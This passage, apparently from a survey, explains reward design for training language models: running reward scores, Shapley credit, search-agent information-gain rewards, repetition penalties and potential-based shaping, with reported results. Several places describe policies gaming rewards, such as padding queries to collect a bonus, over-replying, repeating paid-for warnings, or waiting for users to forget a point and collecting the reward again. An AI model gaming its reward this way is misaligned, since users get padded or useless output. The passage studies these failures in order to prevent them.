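$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \bar r_K\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \bar r_k\big)^2$$

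The bar means that training treats the value as a fixed target, so the earlier score moves towards the later one. In the main experiments, the lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term a weight of 0.1.

The lookahead term turns a running score into an average. Suppose that 60% of the training responses that begin with the dose go on to give the warning and end with a score of 7, while 40% stop there and end with 4. After the dose the text is the same in both groups, so the model has to give them the same running score *m*. The expected squared error is

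$$0.6\,(7-m)^2 + 0.4\,(4-m)^2$$

which is smallest when *m* is the mean, 5.8. The smoothness term leads to the same answer one token at a time. The score before the last token becomes the average final score from that point, the score before that becomes the average of those averages, and so on back to the start. At each token, the ideal output is therefore the expected final reward given the text so far.

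The table breaks down Nikulkov's accuracy results for half-finished responses by base model and adds the accuracy on full responses.

| Base model | Halfway, ordinary | Halfway, coherent | Full response, ordinary | Full response, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
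| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

Accuracy on full responses barely changed at these settings. But with Llama 3.1 8B, raising the lookahead term's weight to 1 while leaving out the smoothness term reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 72.8%.

The running scores only approximate the expected final score. If they were exact, the remaining error (the final score minus the running score) would be uncorrelated with the running score. The two were positively correlated, so the final score tended to be above a high running score and below a low one.

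### What an increment measures

The earlier example about the capital of Italy shows how to read these scores. The nickname "The Eternal City" first lowered the running score and then partly restored it. Nikulkov also tried two misleading endings, and both lowered the score: "Rome, GA", a city in the American state of Georgia, and "Rome, also known as The City of Love".

The two answers with nicknames are identical up to the word "The", so their running scores, which depend only on the text so far, are the same up to that word. The drop before it can't depend on whether the nickname is correct, because the nickname hasn't appeared yet. The drop reflects an average over possible endings, some of them wrong. When "Eternal City" appears, part of the recovery comes from ruling out an error, so the increase doesn't measure only the value of the fact.

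Part of the drop after "It is" may have a similar explanation, since the answer could still name the wrong city at that point. Nikulkov attributes the drop to a preference for direct answers. The final scores partly support this reading, because "It is Rome" scored lower than "Rome" even though both answers were complete and correct.

An increment thus measures a change in expectation, which depends on how the text is likely to continue. This can hide payment for a repeat. Suppose a reward model gives 7 points to *d* followed by *w*, and 10 points if *w′* follows. If 90% of responses that reach *w* add one repeat, the expected score after *w* is

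$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 7 = 9.7$$

Writing *w′* raises the running score by only 0.3, although the model still gives 3 points for the second warning. The other 2.7 points appear as a drop when a response stops after *w*. A developer who looked only at the 0.3 increase might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to discount the second warning. To measure the marginal contribution of *w′*, the developer has to compare the final scores of two finished answers, as in the four-version test.

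The expected continuation at first reflects the responses in the preference data, but it also changes during training. If the policy learns to repeat warnings less often, the old running scores after *w* will be out of date. This caused little harm in Nikulkov's experiments. A reward model trained this way could also serve as the value model, the network that predicts later reward during training. One version used 27% less peak memory than the standard setup. An LLM judge preferred one of the resulting policies in 33.7% of comparisons and the other in 34.3%, which was not a significant difference.

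### Shapley values in training

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the units of a response, which can be tokens in short texts, grammatical phrases in longer ones, or whole sentences. The value of a set of units is the score the reward model gives the response when blanks replace all the other units. Each unit receives its Shapley share at the point where it ends, and a setting determines how much of the original score stays at the end of the response.

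*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example from a film review task. The policy completes the prompt "While some scenes were" by saying that they were initially disturbing to sit through but contributed to a powerful and moving story. The total score is about 10 points, with "moving" receiving 4.0, "powerful" 2.2, and "disturbing" −0.5. An older method that divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights cannot give a word a negative share.

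An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of units. Three sentences have 8 subsets, but 20 tokens have more than a million. Cao and colleagues therefore approximate the shares with Owen values. This method puts units in groups and considers different subsets of a unit's own group, but includes or excludes every other group as a whole. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of units.

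Grouping can change how much credit each repeat gets. Three identical warnings worth 3 points in total have Shapley values of 1 each. If two of them form a group and the third stands alone, the Owen values are 0.75 for each grouped warning and 1.5 for the third.

The table shows the average reward on test prompts, over five runs. An equal split gives every token the same share of the score.

| Task | Policy | Score at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
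|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

LLM judges also preferred SCAR's output to the output of the policy trained with one final score in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU hours with phrases as units and 48 with tokens, and both versions reached similar rewards.

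These experiments provide little evidence about repetition. The film reviews had at most 24 generated tokens and the summaries at most 53, which leaves little room for a second warning. The evaluation also did not measure repeated content, so the results can't show whether the apparent gain of 1.5 points for a repeat affects real policies.

The shares also depend on how well the reward model scores incomplete text. Zhang criticises methods that score unfinished responses, because the reward model was trained on complete ones. But a response with blanks in the middle is unusual for the reward model too, and Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation. Removing whole sentences should cause less trouble, since the paracetamol answer remains readable without *w*.

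The method also assigns the value 0 to an empty response, but the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If a developer added 3 points to every score, the first sentence added in each order would receive those 3 points. Averaged over all orders, each of the three sentences would gain 1 point, although comparisons between complete answers would not change.

### Why redistribution cannot repair the score

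Cao and colleagues prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged. Let *c*<sub>i</sub>(*y*) be the share of part *i* in response *y*. Because the shares add up to the original score, for any policy π

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_i c_i(y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

A policy that maximises one side also maximises the other, so the division can speed up learning without changing the goal. This is an advantage if the reward model is right, but the same proof shows that the division doesn't correct errors in the reward model.

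Suppose the reward model adds up statements and gives the three-sentence answer 10 points. All three rules then give *w′* a share of 3, as the first table shows. A developer could use another rule that gave *w′* nothing and moved its 3 points to *d* or *w*, but the answer would still earn 10 points, compared with 7 for the answer that stops after *w*. Best-of-*N* sampling uses only the total, so it would still choose the answer with the repeat.

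Better credit assignment could even make the problem appear sooner. In the summarisation experiments described earlier, people liked the summaries less once optimisation went too far. A method that reaches high scores in fewer steps may reach that point earlier. Its higher test rewards would not reveal the problem, because they come from the same reward model.

Shares can still help a developer find where a reward model rewards the same content twice, by comparing the Shapley share of *w* with and without the repeat. Under coverage, the share falls from 3 to 1.5 when the answer also includes *w′*, but under a sum it stays at 3. Equal shares for *w* and *w′* are not evidence of double counting, because interchangeable sentences have equal shares under both coverage and a sum. Removing the extra reward requires a change to the total, such as the penalty for redundant steps that Wen and colleagues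 subtract from an agent's reward.

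## Rewards that pay only for new information

Most rewards that give no credit for repetition were designed for search agents, language models that query a search engine several times before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a search that finds new information earns no more than one that returns a page the agent has already read, unless the new information changes the answer.

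### Improvement over the best match so far

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on questions that require facts from several documents. The training data list the documents needed for each question. After each search, the method compares every retrieved document with every needed one, using a similarity measure that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.

Let *c*<sub>i,t</sub> be the highest similarity between needed document *i* and any document from search *t*. Let *m*<sub>i</sub> be the highest similarity from all earlier searches, starting at 0. With *n* needed documents, the gain from search *t* is

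$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_{i,t} - m_i,\; 0)$$

The method then raises each *m*<sub>i</sub> to *c*<sub>i,t</sub> if the new match is better. The reward for the search is *G*<sub>t</sub> − *P*<sub>t</sub>, where the penalty *P*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the retrieved documents that an earlier search had already returned.

Suppose a user asks which organ an overdose of the active ingredient in Panadol can damage. Document A identifies the ingredient as paracetamol, and document B describes liver damage from paracetamol. The first search returns three pages, with a best match of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Its gain is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and there is no penalty. The table shows four possible second searches.

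| Pages from the second search | Match with A | Match with B | Gain | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three new pages, one on liver damage | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two new pages, one on liver damage, and the old page on Panadol | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| Three new pages that name the ingredient again | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same three pages | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

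Repeated information gets no reward in the last two rows, but the penalty applies only to identical documents. The second row shows a weakness, since one familiar page makes the reward negative even though the search finds the missing fact.

The gains over a whole run add up to the average of the final values of *m*<sub>i</sub>. That average can't exceed 1, and more searches for the same fact raise it only if they find a closer match. The average resembles a coverage function that gives partial credit for partial matches.

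Wang and colleagues tested the gain and the penalty separately. The table shows exact-match accuracy averaged over four sets of questions. The 7B runs also had a reward for using suitable search terms.

| Reward for each search | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| Penalty only | 19.0% | 34.0% |
| Gain only | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Gain and penalty | 30.0% | 36.2% |

The gain accounted for almost all of the smaller model's improvement, but it helped the larger model only in combination with the penalty. These differences are hard to interpret because one of the four sets has only 125 questions, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs.

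### Confidence in the correct answer

A list of needed documents is expensive to produce. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, use only the correct answer *a*\*. They measure how probable the policy finds this answer after a search, then replace the search results with random documents from other questions and measure again. With *N* random replacements, the information gain is

$$\text{IG}_t = \log \pi(a^* \mid \text{real results}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \pi(a^* \mid \text{random results}_j)$$

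Each logarithm is an average over the tokens of the answer.

One of the paper's examples is the question "Who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" The first search returns a page about Wilhelm Wundt that also names his father, Maximilian. With this page, the log-probability of the correct answer is −2.07, compared with −3.59 for random documents, a gain of 1.52. A second search, for Wundt's father, finds the same name but still has a gain of 0.74, which corresponds to an increase in per-token probability from about 32% to 66%.

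The second search repeated a fact, but it may still have been useful, because the agent's notes after the first search mentioned only Wilhelm. The repeat could have drawn the agent's attention to a detail it had missed. Confidence can also rise for a bad reason, as it did when small models were given reprints of one news story. A reward based on confidence does not distinguish between these cases.

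Later searches bring smaller gains on average. For questions that need one fact, the mean gain was 1.18 for the first search and 0.24 for the second. For questions that need several facts, it was 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31 for the first three searches.

Before training, Liang and colleagues set gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, compress very large ones and multiply negative ones by 0.1. They also divide the bonus by the length of the query because, without this step, the policy learned to write long queries that received the bonus on more tokens.

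Reducing the negative gains mattered most. With the negative gains at full strength, the average number of searches fell from about 1.85 per question towards 1, and accuracy fell from 43.0% to 39.1%. Removing the information gain altogether gave an accuracy of 40.3%.

Penalties can deter useful searches. Suppose a search earns 0.5 with probability *q* and otherwise loses 1. It is worth making only if 0.5*q* exceeds 1 − *q*, so *q* must be above two thirds. If the loss is 0.1, *q* only needs to be above one sixth.

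With the adjustments, the policy made 1.3 searches on one-fact questions, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, the method that IG-Search extends. On harder questions, it made 2.4 and AutoRefine made 2.3. The reward seems to have reduced searching mainly where one search was enough.

### A potential over established facts

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) introduces FactAgent, an agent that writes the facts it finds into a store. A program groups facts with the same meaning into clusters and estimates how useful each cluster is from several attempts at the same question. If *N* attempts contain cluster *C* and *S* of those attempts reach the right answer, its utility is

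$$V(C) = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar p$$

where *p̄* is the share of all attempts that succeed. The potential Φ of a store adds up the utilities of its distinct clusters and limits the result to between −1 and 1. The reward for adding facts is the change in this potential:

$$\Phi = \tanh\Big(\sum_{C\ \text{in store}} V(C)\Big), \qquad r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

Suppose three of six attempts at the Panadol question succeed, and only those three record paracetamol as the ingredient. This fact has a utility of 3.5/4 − 0.5 = 0.375, so adding it to an empty store earns 0.36. Restating it in other words earns nothing, because the store already contains the cluster. If the program fails to recognize the paraphrase and creates a second cluster with the same utility, the restatement earns 0.28.

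The utilities measure correlation, so an irrelevant fact that happens to appear in successful attempts also earns a reward.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, FactAgent averaged 51.2% accuracy on seven question sets. Accuracy fell to 48.9% when only identical facts could share a cluster, and to 40.5% without the step rewards. The drop to 48.9% is consistent with a benefit from recognising paraphrases. But exact matching also leaves fewer attempts per cluster, which makes the utilities less reliable, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

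### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Adding the change in a potential to an existing reward is called potential-based shaping. With a discount factor γ, the extra reward for moving from state *s*<sub>t</sub> to *s*<sub>t+1</sub> is γΦ(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>t</sub>). Over an episode of *T* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

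If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, shaping adds −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) to the total reward, which no later action can change. Shaping therefore doesn't change the best policy, but it can speed up learning by rewarding progress early.

This guarantee is a limitation when the original reward gives points for repetition. Suppose an additive reward gives 7 points to *d w* and 10 to *d w w′*, and a developer uses coverage as the potential. If the potential is reset to 0 at the end, the totals stay at 7 and 10. Without the reset, they become 14 and 17. The repeat adds 3 points either way, and to remove them the developer has to replace the additive reward with coverage. Search agents avoid this problem because their original reward depends on the final answer and gives nothing for repeated facts.

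The FactAgent paper states that its shaping preserves the best policy, but its formulas do not meet the conditions for this. They never return the potential to zero, so of two agents that give the same answer, the one with the more useful store earns more reward. The utilities also change as the policy changes. In practice, the weight on the step rewards affected accuracy, which was 47.8% at a weight of 0.3, 51.2% at 0.5 and 45.2% at 0.7. Some of this variation could reflect differences in learning speed, since training stopped after a fixed number of steps.

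### Similarity to earlier messages

A reward can be called "information gain" without checking whether the information is new to the user. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer a series of questions in one conversation. Its information gain reward measures how much the retrieved passages overlap with the correct answer to the current question. The reward counts only the best search in each turn, so repeated searches within a turn earn nothing extra. But it deducts nothing for information the user received in earlier turns, so the same passage can earn the reward again whenever it overlaps with the current correct answer.

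The emotional support system *PEER* does use the conversation history. It divides the reward *r* by two terms that grow with similarity:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r}{(1 + \tau\, s_{\text{hist}})(1 + \tau\, s_{\text{group}})}$$

Here *s*<sub>hist</sub> is the reply's average similarity to all earlier messages, and *s*<sub>group</sub> is its average similarity to the other replies sampled for the same prompt. The factor τ reduces the penalty for greetings and other short replies. It is 0.12 when the sampled replies average one word, 0.5 at five words and 0.99 at fifteen.

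Averaging similarity over the history weakens the correction in long conversations. Suppose a fresh reply has a similarity of 0.2 to every earlier message, while a copied warning has a similarity of 1 to one message and 0.2 to the rest. With τ close to 1, the copy's reward is 25% lower than the fresh reply's when there are two earlier messages, but only 6% lower when there are ten. Using the highest similarity, as StepSearch does, would keep the reduction at 40% regardless of the conversation's length.

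Adding these terms raised *PEER*'s diversity rating from 67.9 to 78.5 and its average rating from 86.6 to 88.9, but its safety rating fell from 96.3 to 91.6. A similarity penalty might discourage repeated advice to seek help, but the experiment did not examine why safety fell. It also did not test the two terms separately. The second term encourages variety among replies that the user never sees together, so it could account for much of the gain in diversity.

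### When one more repeat costs nothing

An averaged penalty also gives a policy little reason to stop repeating itself. Suppose each reply has a repetition score *q* between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the mean score *q̄* of all *n* replies. One more reply changes the penalty by

$$\frac{q_{\text{new}} - \bar q}{n + 1}$$

Four replies with repetition scores of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.6. A fifth reply with a score of 0.8 raises the mean by only 0.04, while a new but useless remark with a score of 0 would instead lower it to 0.48. Once all the replies are equally repetitive, adding another one like them does not change the mean.

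*SHUSH* (Liang, Homsi and Datta, 2026) identifies this weakness in the reward for MMDuet2, an assistant that watches a video and decides when to speak. In a test with 1,723 moments that called for a reply, MMDuet2 replied 6,961 times. While an answer is due, its main reward tracks the quality of its latest answer, so repeating an answer of the same quality leaves that reward unchanged. The separate penalty for repetition is an average over replies.

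SHUSH replaces this with a reward that depends on the number of replies. It matches each reply to at most one stretch of video that calls for an answer, and each stretch to at most one reply:

$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\sum_i c_i w_i}{N_{\text{match}} + \gamma N_{\text{out}} + \beta^2 N_{\text{gt}}}$$

For each matched reply, *c*<sub>i</sub> is a content score from an LLM judge and *w*<sub>i</sub> is a weight for timing. The denominator counts the matched replies, the unmatched replies and the stretches where an answer is due. A higher γ increases the penalty for unmatched replies, and a higher β emphasizes answering every time an answer is due more strongly.

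This has the same form as the *F*<sub>1</sub>@*K* score for factual claims, but the matching prevents repeats from counting as further successes. If the paracetamol answer has to make two points, the dose and the warning, and γ and β are both 1, then *d w* scores 4/4 = 1. Adding *w′* lowers the score to 4/5, and another repeat lowers it to 4/6. Each repeat lowers the score by less than the one before, but the reduction never reaches zero, and a useless new remark lowers the score as much as a repeat would.

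An extra reply raises *R* only if it adds more than *R*/2 to the sum of matched scores. Suppose one answer is due and the first reply scores 0.5. A second reply then has to score above 0.75 to raise *R*. If the first reply scores 0.75, even a perfect second reply lowers *R* from 0.75 to 0.67. The rule can therefore discourage an assistant from correcting a mostly right answer.

The table shows how often the models replied at the right time. Precision is the share of replies that matched a moment, and recall is the share of moments that got a reply.

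| Model | Replies per moment | Precision | Recall | *F*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDuet2 | 4.04 | 16.1% | 65.2% | 25.9% |
| New reward, β = 1.5 | 1.63 | 32.0% | 52.1% | 39.6% |
| New reward, γ = 1.5 | 0.71 | 41.8% | 29.5% | 34.6% |

Much of this gain in *F*<sub>1</sub> is expected, because the new reward has nearly the same formula as the test. A version of *F*<sub>1</sub> that also counted correct content rose from 10.3% to 15.4% and 13.8%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers had to rebuild MMDuet2's unreleased starting model before applying their reward.

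On another set of videos, the new reward made the assistant reply more often. MMDuet2 replied 0.54 times per expected answer, while the two new policies replied 1.72 and 0.79 times, and *F*<sub>1</sub> rose from 24.8% to about 42%. On a set where an answer was due 81% of the time, *F*<sub>1</sub> fell from 71.8% to 68.0% and 49.5%.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Standard reinforcement learning makes the Markov assumption, under which the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. A coverage reward breaks this assumption if the state leaves out the past, because the value of a warning depends on whether the answer already contains it. Including the whole history in the state restores the assumption, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the history's length. A language model already reads the preceding text, so it can take the history into account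 unless the conversation is too long for its context. Finding a good policy may still be hard.

Prajapat and colleagues study this problem for any submodular reward *F*. Their algorithm, SubPO, changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \nabla \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big(\sum_{j \ge i} \Delta(s_{j+1} \mid \tau_{0:j}) - b(\tau_{0:i})\Big)\right]$$

Here τ<sub>0:j</sub> is the history up to step *j*, Δ is the marginal gain from the next state, and *b* is a baseline. This is an ordinary policy gradient with marginal gains in place of rewards.

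Under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward on every problem of this kind, even when every action has a predictable result.

Better guarantees require restrictions. For example, an algorithm can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of the best reward, or about 63%, when the agent can move from any state to any other in a single step with high probability and the policy is a table of probabilities for each time step. Choosing sentences freely from a fixed list would resemble this setting, but a language model's policy is not such a table.

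The other guarantee depends on the curvature of the reward, which measures how far a marginal gain can fall:

$$c = 1 - \min_{A,\, s \notin A} \frac{\Delta(s \mid A)}{F(\{s\})}$$

For a policy in table form, SubPO earns at least a fraction 1 − *c* of the best reward, where *c* is the reward function's curvature. A plain sum has a curvature of 0. If a second liver warning keeps 1 of its 3 points, the curvature is at least 2/3, so the guarantee is at most one third. If the second warning is worth nothing, as with the coverage function in the paracetamol example, the curvature is 1 and the guarantee is zero.

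In experiments, none of which involved text, SubPO worked better than this guarantee suggests. With an additive reward, a simulated drone kept returning to the area with the most gorilla nests, and a simulated race car and walking robot learned to stay still, because the same view earned the same reward at every step. When rewarded for marginal gains instead, all three learned to cover new ground. In a building with two rooms, a policy without access to its history explored mostly one room, while a policy with access learned to visit the other.

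### What each design needs

The table compares the information that each method uses.

| Method | Reference data | How it detects a repeat | What a repeat earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | Needed documents | Shared words; identical documents | Nothing, or a penalty if the document is identical |
| IG-Search | Correct answer | Change in the policy's confidence | A reward if confidence rises enough |
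| FactAgent | Correct answer and several attempts | Clusters of facts | Nothing if the clusters are right |
| *PEER* | None beyond those for its ordinary reward | Average similarity | A smaller share of the reward |
| SHUSH | Times and reference answers | One-to-one matching | A lower total score |
| SubPO | A value function from the designer | That function | Its marginal gain |

A search agent reads the documents itself, so its search history is a reasonable record of the information it has. A conversation is a poorer record of what a user knows, because it shows what the assistant wrote but not what the user noticed or already knew. None of these methods would detect that a pharmacist doesn't need even the first liver warning.

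### Corrections and reminders

Similar statements aren't necessarily redundant. FactAgent's developers found that their similarity measure gave scores above 0.95 to some statements and their negations, to facts with different numbers, and to pairs such as "investor in" and "CEO of". They therefore added rules that require negations and numbers to match before two facts can share a cluster.

*PEER*'s formula has no such check. If an assistant first writes that the daily limit is 18 tablets and then corrects it to 8, the two messages are nearly identical, but the second may be the most important one in the conversation. An entailment test, like the one CORE uses to select claims, would treat them as distinct because neither limit implies the other. StepSearch reduces the problem by comparing documents with what the question requires, so two similar pages can both earn a reward if they match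 different needed documents.

A separate objection is that StepSearch and FactAgent treat a fact as permanently found once the agent has found it, which would be wrong for a user who forgets and needs a reminder. The remedy described earlier multiplies a fact's value by the probability that the user has forgotten it. If rereading the liver warning subtracts 1 point, repeating it is worthwhile once that probability exceeds one third.

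A policy could exploit this by waiting for the user to forget and collecting the reward again. A potential equal to the point's value times ρ, the probability that the user still remembers it, would prevent that. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.3 for the liver warning, the policy loses 2.1 points, and a successful reminder only recovers them. However, ρ is hard to estimate because these systems collect no data on what users remember. With SHUSH, annotators can more simply mark a later time when the same warning is due again.

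### Controlled comparisons

The search-agent papers each report gains over earlier methods, but their training data and other settings differ. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods using the same code and the same 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer. IGPO, a relative of IG-Search, rewards each turn for the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. GiGPO compares actions taken in similar situations across attempts, and Tree-GRPO compares branches that start from the same point.

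The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions. Hermes and XML are two formats for calling the search tool.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, XML | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, XML | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
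| Qwen2.5 7B Base, XML | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

The simplest reward had the best average in three of the five settings. IGPO, the only one of the four that measures information gain, was never the best and did very badly with the base model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's confidence is too noisy to show whether a search helped.

IGPO also did not prevent repeated searching. In a further test on 2,000 questions, its searches had an overlap rate of 40%, compared with 4% for Search-R1. The reward may not have caused most of this overlap, because the untrained model's rate was already 36%. IGPO still had the highest accuracy in this test, at 66.1% compared with 64.0% for Search-R1. Repeated searches can waste time without making the answers worse, and some may help.

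Many studies use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacks supporting documents for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Adding the missing documents for training raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, a larger effect than the choice of reward had. IG-Search and FactAgent also used 2018 Wikipedia collections, so their reported gains might change with a complete one. The comparison did not include either of them or StepSearch, which keeps an explicit record of earlier matches, whereas IGPO measures confidence.
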